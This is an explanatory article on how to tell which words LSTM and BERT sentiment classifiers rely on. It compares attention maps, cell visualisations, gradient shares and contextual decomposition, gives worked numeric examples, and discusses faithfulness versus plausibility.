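# What LSTM and BERT text classifiers rely on: attention maps, word attributions and error analysis as evidence

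## LSTM and BERT classifiers, and what it means to rely on a word

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a review as favourable or unfavourable. Many classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into vectors (lists of numbers), combine the vectors through many multiplications and additions, and output a probability for each class. The numbers the network multiplies by and adds are its parameters. Engineers train the network by running labelled examples through it and gradually adjusting the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels.

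Two especially common designs for text classifiers are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, and BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, while BERT processes the whole text at once and is trained on a very large body of general prose before it is used for classification. Large generative models have since taken over many language tasks, but BERT was still commonly used in language-processing research in 2026. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) count models of BERT's type as one of three main families of language model. Their examples include a BERT classifier that detects fake news and another that sorts tweets by sentiment.

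Neither an LSTM nor a BERT classifier learns a rule that a person could read. BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions presented in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 110 million parameters, and reading through them would not explain its decisions. Finding out why such a classifier flagged one review and missed another takes experiments, and it helps to know how the model processes a word between receiving the text and producing a probability.

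### One sentence through an LSTM

Suppose an LSTM classifier that picks out favourable reviews is given the five-word review "not a waste of time". Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the classifier receives. For this LSTM, each token is one word. The software then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a table learned during training. The entry for "waste" is the same whether the review reads "a waste of time" or "not a waste of time", because context is only taken into account at the next stage.

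An LSTM steps through the embeddings from left to right and carries two vectors along. The cell state $c_t$ works as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is its output at step $t$. Gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of the memory survives each step, how much new material enters, and how much of the result shows up in the hidden state. With $x_t$ for the embedding at step $t$, the usual form, which *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021) also follows, is

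$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
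$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are parameters, $[h_{t-1}, x_t]$ is the previous hidden state joined to the current embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1. Another variant, which *LSTM* (2015) gives in full, adds "peephole" terms that also feed the cell state into the gates.

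The addition in the fourth line helps gradients pass through a long text. Training relies on gradients, and a gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input or a parameter changes slightly. In a plain recurrent network, gradients tend to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large over many steps. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the memory cell avoids both problems because its connection to itself has a fixed weight of one. Gers and colleagues later added the forget gate, which can lower that weight and so clear the memory.

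An example with made-up values for a single number of the cell state shows how the words mix. Suppose "not" brings the state from 0 to 0.8. At "a", the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate 0.05 and the candidate 0.2, so the state becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. At "waste", with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4, it becomes 0.9 × 0.77 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.493. An output gate of 0.7 then gives a hidden state of about 0.32. Of the 0.493, "not" contributed 0.684 and "waste" contributed −0.2, so the hidden state at the position of "waste" is positive because of "not".

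At that position the network has not yet reached "of time". Many LSTM classifiers therefore run a second LSTM from right to left and join the two hidden states at each position. This combination is called a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) used 150 numbers per direction, which gave each position 300 in total, the same as the size of their embeddings.

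The network must combine the five hidden states into one vector for the whole review. It can take the last state of each direction, average all the states, or take a weighted average with weights it computes for each text. These attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A final linear layer multiplies this vector by learned weights and adds a constant to produce a logit, the raw score for the class. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit $z$ into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of −0.85 gives 0.30.

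### The same sentence through BERT

BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. Common words have their own entries, while a rarer word such as "unwatchable" may be split into two or three pieces. The software puts a special token, [CLS], before the text and a separator, [SEP], after it, which turns the five-word review into seven tokens. For each token, BERT adds up three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one that shows which text it belongs to when the input is a pair. Self-attention, the next operation, gets information about word order only from the position vector.

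Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the architecture behind BERT, on self-attention. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying $x_i$ with three learned matrices. It compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, turns the results into attention weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

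$$
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j
$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, 64 in BERT-base. If the attention weight from "waste" to "not" is 0.5, the value vector of "not" makes up half of the weighted average computed for "waste".

Each such computation is called a head. BERT-base runs twelve heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. A residual connection adds the vector that entered the step back to the output, so a position's earlier content is carried forward even if attention doesn't copy it. A normalisation then rescales the sum. A small feed-forward network follows, also with a residual connection. It processes each position separately, so attention is the only part of the encoder that moves information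 from one word to another. Twelve layers of twelve heads produce 144 grids of attention weights. For a five-word review split into seven tokens, each grid has 49 entries, which makes 7,056 weights in total. This is one reason why reading them takes more than a single picture.

The usual classifier uses only the last layer's vector at [CLS], 768 numbers that Devlin and colleagues call $C$. The class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$, where softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With two classes, $W$ holds 1,536 numbers, the only parameters that the classification task adds. The rest come from pre-training on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, in which the model was trained to restore hidden word pieces (15% of all pieces were selected for prediction) and to recognise whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts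 old and new parameters together. The old ones need adjusting because, as Devlin and colleagues note, the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A probability becomes a decision once someone sets a threshold, commonly 0.5. If the classifier gives "not a waste of time" a probability of 0.30 of being favourable, it misses the review. Since the review truly belongs to the sought class, this is a false negative. An invented test set of 1,000 reviews, 200 of them favourable, shows all four outcomes:

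| | Classifier outputs "favourable" | Classifier outputs "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly favourable | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Truly unfavourable | 20 false positives | 780 true negatives |

Recall is the share of the target class that the classifier finds, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of its "favourable" predictions that are right, here 160 of 180, or 89%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 94%, even though the classifier missed one in five favourable reviews. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch some of the 40 missed reviews but would usually add false positives.

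Researchers often report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, trained both architectures on the same data, with an attention layer on top of each. On single sentences from film reviews, BERT's F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.91 and the LSTM's was 0.76. But the LSTM, the older design, did better on much longer documents, scoring 0.87 to BERT's 0.82 on hospital records about anaemia that averaged about 2,180 words.

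### A position is not a word

By the time either network reaches its output layer, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from "not", "of" and "time", so an attention weight on that position applies to the mixture. Tutek and Šnajder make this point about BiLSTMs, where every hidden state depends on the whole text, and they also measured how much mixing occurs.

Tutek and Šnajder sent each hidden state through the output layer alone, as if it had received all of the attention weight. In one sentence from a film-review dataset, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full sentence. Averaged over the whole dataset, a single position gave a probability of 0.71 for one version of the model; on news articles it gave 0.89. They then retrained the networks with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own embedding.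 The averages fell to 0.59 on the film reviews and 0.62 on the news articles, while F1 dropped by less than one percentage point. The original networks had therefore spread the evidence over many positions without needing to, and their training had not penalized this.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how much each input token contributes to BERT's hidden vectors. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus, averaging 58 tokens each, through the pre-trained BERT-base. They computed the gradient of every hidden vector with respect to each input embedding, then used the sizes of these gradients to calculate each token's share in the vector. The median share of a token in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer six and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some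 other token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

A token's own share was still about six times what it would get from an equal split among the 58 tokens, which is less than 2%. Most of the added context also came from near neighbours, except for [CLS], whose vector the classifier normally uses. When Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer back to the input, it identified the right token 93% of the time. A small share is compatible with such accurate recovery because the test only involves picking the right token from among those in the same text, and a modest trace may be enough for that. However, gradient shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as how much information a vector holds, and the model had not yet been fine-tuned for any classification task.

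### What "rely on" can mean

In one sense, a classifier relied on a word if deleting that word would change its output. For example, the predicted probability that a review is favourable may fall sharply when "not" is deleted. Researchers call this kind of deletion erasure, and it shows only how the network's output depends on its input. In "dull and boring", either adjective may be enough for an unfavourable verdict, so deleting one changes little, even though deleting both would change a great deal.

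An engineer may instead want to know how information moved through the network. The effect of "not" could pass first to the position of "waste" and from there into the pooled vector. An attention map, which shades each word by its attention weight, would then be darkest on "waste". The map would be correct about that last step, but someone using it to find which input word mattered would pick "waste" instead of "not".

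Most readers asked to point to the important words would mark "not" and "waste" together, and they could do so without having seen the classifier. Their marks are evidence about the text and about readers. Agreement with readers can't establish that the network used the same words, because a network can reach the right answer through a shortcut, a surface feature that happens to go with the label in the training data.

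Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this gap with the existing terms "faithful" and "plausible", and criticise researchers for often conflating them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a network has learned that favourable reviews in its training data tend to end with an exclamation mark, and it uses little else. A heat map that shades only the exclamation mark is faithful, though most people would take it for a malfunction, while a map that shades "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful.

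Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer. The system would therefore do well in a user study, even though its highlights don't show how the classifier reached its answer. For this reason, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They illustrate the stakes with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model arrived at it.

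Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Tutek and Šnajder, writing in the same year, define a faithful attention distribution as one that puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would judge relevant, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. Their measurements of mixing do not depend on this definition. Five years later, Palikhe and colleagues still list the tension between the two properties as an open difficulty, and a worse one for language models than for simpler systems.

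Any heat map also depends on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more to the network than others, and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. The phrase "not a waste" violates independence, because the effect of "waste" depends on whether "not" precedes it, and separate scores for the two words can't fully express that. Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies the network's computation, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

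Even a faithful highlight can mislead a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), distinguishes the causes of a decision from the intentions that people read into an explanation of it. Someone who sees "waste" shaded will probably conclude that the network treated the review as a complaint, but the word "not" may have determined the sign of the vector at that position.

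## Reading hidden states in LSTM and BERT classifiers

To find out what happens at "waste" in "not a waste of time", an engineer can record the network's state vectors as it processes the review and inspect the numbers, usually hundreds at each position. Each number is called a "unit" or "neuron", or a "cell" if it belongs to an LSTM's cell state. Researchers developed most of the displays described here between 2015 and 2018, often on language models, which are trained to predict the next character or word. The same displays work on a classifier, but the findings may not carry over, because a language model has to keep track of things that a review classifier can ignore.

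### Colouring a text by one cell

The simplest display prints the text and colours each character or word by the value of one cell. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used tanh(c) for the colour, with red for −1 and blue for +1. In the made-up example from the previous section, one cell had the values 0.8, 0.77 and 0.493 after "not", "a" and "waste". The display would convert these to 0.66, 0.65 and 0.46, so "not" and "a" would look almost equally blue and "waste" somewhat paler. The blue on "a" is left over from "not" and doesn't mean the cell responds to "a".

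Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another started each line at a high value and fell a little with every character until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

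Cells that track quotation marks and line breaks are selected examples, and easy ones, because anyone can check at every character whether the cell tracks them correctly. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, point out that most of the cells in this study had no readable meaning, and that it was unclear how the readable ones combined to produce a prediction.

### Finding other texts that activate the same cells

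A user of the tool LSTMVis starts from a phrase instead of a cell. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, describe the procedure:

1. The user selects a span of words, such as "not a waste", and sets a threshold $\ell$, such as 0.3.
2. The tool collects the set $S_1$ of cells whose values stay at or above $\ell$ at every word of the span. The user can also require that these cells be below $\ell$ just before or after it, which removes cells that are on most of the time.
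3. For other spans in the dataset, running from position $a$ to position $b$, the tool forms the corresponding set $S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$.
4. It ranks these spans by the number of cells that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, prefers spans with fewer extra cells when there is a tie, and displays the top 50.

Suppose "not a waste" activates cells 12, 40 and 97. A span that activates exactly those three cells ranks above one that also activates cell 203, which ranks above one that activates only 12 and 40. If the top results are "never a bore" and "hardly a chore", the user has a hypothesis about negation.

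In one test on a language model trained on newspaper text, Strobelt and colleagues selected "a very marked improvement", and the tool returned only noun phrases, which varied in length and first word. They stress that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis. To check this one, they computed the active cells for every multi-word phrase in a corpus with grammatical labels, and found that the patterns did separate noun phrases from verb phrases. Single readable cells were rare in their text models, apart from cells for quotes, brackets and commas. The tool also misses cells that signal something with a strongly negative value, because the threshold never counts them as active.

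Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a reason for the shortage of readable cells. In their experiments, each word generally changed almost every unit, and each unit could respond strongly to many different words. Meaning was therefore spread over many units. Their tool, RNNVis, summarises this by averaging. For each word $w$ it takes all $n_w$ occurrences in a dataset and computes the mean change in the cell state:

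$$
\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} (c_t - c_{t-1})
$$

RNNVis groups together words that change the same hidden units, along with those units. Averaging each word's effect over its occurrences makes the display stable but removes context, so "waste" after "not" and "waste" on its own are combined in the same average.

Ming and colleagues also tried RNNVis on a sentiment classifier, a gated recurrent unit network (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 50 units, trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. The display separated words like "never" from words like "awesome", but "bad" and "worst" were missing from it, even though they occurred in the data. From this, the co-author using the tool suspected that the classifier handled negative reviews less well. A count of the labels then showed that the training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team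 balanced the data by over-sampling and retrained the network, "worst" and "bad" appeared in the display, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. If the balancing also changed the test set, the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known single readable unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's final cell state, using labelled reviews, and noticed that one unit corresponded to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values fell into two clearly separate groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this unit alone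 classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, which came out mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the unit changed the output. However, the experiment tested only the text that the network generates, not a classifier built on top of it.

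From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The inference doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information a second time. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this with the same network. They trained new classifiers with and without the unit, on single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and on full IMDB reviews. They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text:

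| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on SST | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| All units except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| All units, "Wonderful" added to the text | 52.2% | 91.2% |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changed accuracy. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and found that most beat the sentiment unit on SST. The unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good classifier.

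This still doesn't show what the original classifier relied on, because Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier each time, and retraining can shift weight to other units. In the original classifier, which had all units available, the sentiment unit had a conspicuously large weight. To test whether that classifier relied on the unit, one would have to change the unit's value without changing the weights.

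The last row of the table shows a weakness of the final state. Adding one word brought accuracy on single sentences close to 50%, and adding ten words did the same for full IMDB reviews. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of the sentiment in the current part of the review, so its final value mostly reflects the ending. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the states over the whole text instead, accuracy on SST was 89.1% even with "Wonderful" added. An LSTM classifier that uses only the last state could therefore misclassify a favourable review that ends with a complaint. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post about the same network, also reports weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

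Later work has often looked for directions (weighted sums of many units) rather than single units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes one such direction that mostly captures sentiment across a range of generative models, and reports that changing it affects the models' results on SST.

### Why some cells always seem to match

Suppose an engineer looking for a cell that detects negation tests all 1,024 cells of an LSTM for a correlation with negated phrases. At the 1% significance level, about ten cells (1,024 × 0.01) will pass even if none is related to negation. If the cells were independent, the probability that none passes would be about 1 in 30,000. Across the 9,216 units in BERT-base's layers, about 92 would pass. In practice more may pass, because both the cells and many patterns in text change slowly from word to word. Two slowly changing series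 can easily correlate by chance, and ordinary significance tests don't account for this. Someone who browses coloured texts without a pattern in mind has an even larger problem, because they are in effect testing every cell against every pattern they might notice.

The easiest way for an engineer to filter out chance matches is to write down each rule, for example "cell 40 is above 0.3 within three words of a negation", and test it unchanged on held-out reviews. Of ten chance matches, only 0.1 on average would pass a second test at the 1% level. But held-out reviews usually come from the same source as the first batch, so this test may not reveal whether a cell's apparent meaning depends on the source.

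Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the same unit can seem to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. They computed the final [CLS] vector of BERT-base for about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, then looked at the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest values for a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters pulled a document or a business card out of a bag or pocket.

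To measure how common this was, two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a unit, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random draws. A random direction is a mixture of units with arbitrary weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the network to use it for any concept. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as units did, a pattern in a unit's top sentences is poor evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own.

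Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges its vectors. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so these sentences differ between datasets. Some meanings are stable across datasets. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the unit's value increased, but only 1.9% did so in all four. The study used BERT without fine-tuning, and training on labels could make some directions more consistent. An engineer can check a fine-tuned model by repeating the search on a second dataset, with a few random directions for comparison.

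Researchers can also try to find a unit's meaning by constructing artificial inputs that activate it as strongly as possible. But these phrases are often ungrammatical, and the unit may be responding to something like repetition (*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, 2023).

A cell can pass tests on new text and on a second dataset and still play no part in the decision, because the output layer may give it almost no weight. To check this, the engineer replaces the cell's value with its average at every step, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and records how much the logit changes on reviews with and without negation. The average is usually a better replacement than zero, which may be a value the cell never takes. Doing the same with a hundred randomly chosen cells shows how large a change to expect from any cell. An unchanged logit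 doesn't prove that the cell played no part, since other cells may carry the same information.

Switching off parts of a network can also help explain errors. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposes looking for cases where removing part of a representation improves the decision. For example, if a classifier mislabels a favourable review but labels it correctly with cell 40 switched off, cell 40 contributed to the error.

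In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on inputs that activated its more readable units, meaning those that a simple rule describes well. The paper's explanation is that such units may be tracking shortcuts.

Researchers now call units that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. A more recent remedy, used mainly on generative models, is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. According to *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), the field lacked good measures of whether they do, and relied on rough indicators and time-consuming manual inspection. A longer list also makes it more likely that some feature will match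 a concept by chance.

### Maps of whole texts

Many engineers begin with a scatter plot of the reviews. They take one vector for each review, either the last hidden state of an LSTM or the final [CLS] vector of BERT, and reduce it to two dimensions. They then colour each point by its true label and by whether the classifier got it right. The misclassified reviews often lie in the middle of the negative cluster, which seems to explain the errors.

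Finding the final vector of a misclassified favourable review among those of negative reviews mostly restates the error. The output layer divides the space of final vectors with a flat boundary and, at a threshold of 0.5, classifies everything on one side as negative. Every favourable review misclassified as negative is on that side, so it will usually appear among the negative reviews.

The map may also misrepresent how deep inside the cluster the review lies. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the vectors along the direction in which they vary most and the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Two points are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map, but points that are close on the map may differ greatly in one of the 766 directions it leaves out, and the direction that separates the classes can be among those.

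The other popular method, t-SNE, distorts distances further. It first turns the distances between the original vectors $x_i$ into neighbour probabilities:

$$
p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}
$$

t-SNE averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ to get a single value $p_{ij}$ for each pair, up to a constant factor. It then moves the points on the map to minimize $\sum p_{ij} \log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, where $q_{ij}$ is the pair's neighbour probability on the map, computed from map distances with a different formula. The width $\sigma_i$ is larger where points are sparse, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. Pairs that are far apart have a $p_{ij}$ near zero and add almost nothing to the sum, so the gaps between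 clusters carry little information. A different random start or neighbour setting can also produce a different map. A misclassified review at the edge of the negative cluster therefore isn't necessarily one that the classifier almost got right.

The classifier's logit is a better measure of how close a missed review came to being caught. A review with a logit of −0.85 has a probability of about 0.3, so a lower threshold could catch it, but one with a logit of −6 has a probability of only about 0.002. Plotting the logit on the horizontal axis lets readers see this difference.

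Neighbours are more informative when the engineer computes them from all 768 numbers in the vector. If nearly all of a missed review's nearest neighbours are then true negatives, the encoder has given the review almost the same vector as those negatives, and the problem arose before the output layer. The neighbours can also help sort missed reviews into groups, but they don't identify the word that caused a miss, and they can't rule out a wrong label.

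When Bolukbasi and colleagues mapped their sentences with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, the sentences formed separate clusters by dataset. As a similar precaution, they trained a linear classifier on the full vectors to tell the datasets apart, and its high accuracy confirmed that the separation was real.

### Connecting states to input words

Maps and cell displays show the state, but the reader has to guess which words produced it. In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018) directly measured how the state depends on the input words. For a delay of $\tau$ words, they computed the gradient of every cell at step $t$ with respect to every number in the embedding at step $t-\tau$. They averaged the resulting matrices over a whole text and applied singular value decomposition to the average. The largest singular value is the strongest effect that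 a small change of fixed size in the embedding can have on the state, according to the averaged matrix.

In an LSTM language model with 256 cells, a word's average effect on the cell state fell sharply over the first five words or so, but some effect remained after more than twenty. Immediately after a word was read, pronouns had the largest effect, followed by nouns, while conjunctions and prepositions had among the smallest. That ranking makes sense for predicting the next word, but a sentiment classifier could well produce a different one. The average may also hide the effect of words such as "not", because changes that raise a cell's value in some sentences and lower it in others cancel out. Even a strong effect on the cell state can influence the classifier's decision only if it reaches the output layer.

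Contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch and colleagues introduced, goes all the way to the logit. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma_t$ that involves anything else. At the last step $T$, the output weights $W$ turn these into two scores:

$$
h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T, \qquad W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T
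$$

The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$. To get there, the method has to split functions such as tanh, which don't divide neatly into parts. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. With two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$
L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]
$$

For $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = -0.5$, the shares are 0.84 and −0.38, which add to tanh(0.5) = 0.46. The gates then multiply sums of such shares. Products that involve only the phrase and the network's constants go to $\beta$, and those that involve any other word go to $\gamma$.

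This makes it possible to score the interaction between words. Suppose "not a waste" scores +1.2, "not" scores −0.3 and "a waste" scores −1.5. The two separate scores add up to −1.8, so the interaction contributes +3.0. On SST, Murdoch and colleagues found that interaction scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that made it negative.

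Their main example is "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. Contextual decomposition marked "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other scoring methods they tried all marked "favorite" as negative or neutral. They also collected SST reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, and the next best, a gradient method, scored 0.61. For single words, they compared each method's scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier. Contextual decomposition had the highest correlation on SST, at 0.76, but on Yelp its correlation was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an earlier method.

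A method scores well on these tests when it agrees with human labels or with a different classifier, so the tests are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. A method that marks "favorite" as negative might correctly describe how this LSTM processes the word after "used to be". The split is also less complete than the definition suggests, because other words still affect the size of $\beta_t$ through the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues did not split that gate because doing so did not improve their results.

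When an LSTM misclassifies a favourable review, contextual decomposition can show whether it gave "not a waste of time" a positive score that a later complaint outweighed, or never combined "not" with "waste". The rules for splitting the LSTM's state depend on its gates, so they can't be applied to BERT without changes.

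## Attention weights in LSTM classifiers, and whether they explain the prediction

For each prediction, an LSTM classifier that pools its hidden states with attention computes a weight for every position in the text. Shading each word by its weight is easy, and the result looks like an explanation. In 2019 several research groups tested whether attention weights explain the prediction and reached different conclusions. Most groups used small bidirectional LSTMs and public datasets, so an engineer with a similar classifier can repeat nearly all of their experiments.

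### From hidden states to a shaded text

The usual method is additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues devised for machine translation. A binary classifier with BiLSTM states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_i &= v \cdot \tanh(W h_i + b) && \text{score}\\
\alpha_i &= \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)} && \text{attention weight}\\
r &= \sum_i \alpha_i h_i && \text{text vector}\\
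z &= w \cdot r + b_o && \text{logit}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $W$, the vectors $b$, $v$ and $w$, and the number $b_o$ are parameters. The vector $v$ is the same for every text, so training has to find one that gives high scores to useful positions in all of them. The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. In a five-word text, if the score for "waste" is about 3.6 higher than the score for each other word, "waste" gets a weight of 0.9 and the others get 0.025 each.

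The map shades each word according to its weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are never negative, so the shading doesn't show whether a word pushed the logit up or down. That direction depends on $w$, which is not shown on the map. Software often scales the shading so that the largest weight is the darkest, even though that weight may be only 0.02 in a text of 2,000 words.

Such maps became common with the hierarchical attention network, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2016. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes the network's two layers of attention. One averages the word states of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the other averages the sentence states into a document vector. Anyone reading the maps has to combine the weights from both layers, because a word with a weight of 0.8 within its sentence has little weight in the document if the sentence itself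 has a weight of 0.05.

### Why many maps fit one prediction

Because the weights sum to 1, averaging the states and then applying the output layer gives the same logit as applying the output layer to each state and then averaging:

$$
z = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w \cdot h_i + b_o
$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit the classifier would produce if position $i$ had all the weight. Tutek and Šnajder derive this identity for their measurements of mixing. A binary logit is therefore a weighted mean of per-position logits, and many different weightings give the same mean.

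Suppose a classifier of favourable reviews processes "the film was a waste" and its hidden states give the per-position logits in the first row:

| | the | film | was | a | waste | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-position logit $s_i$ | −2.0 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 | | |
| Original weights | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.9 | −2.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 moved to "was" | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −2.95 | 0.05 |
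| "waste" set to zero, rest rescaled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −2.53 | 0.07 |

Moving the attention weight from "waste" to "was" completely changes the map without changing the prediction. The logit at "was" is so low because the BiLSTM has already carried information there from "waste". A weighted mean can't leave the range of the numbers it averages, so any weighting of this sentence gives a probability between 0.05 and 0.12, and the predicted class is already determined before the attention layer computes its weights.

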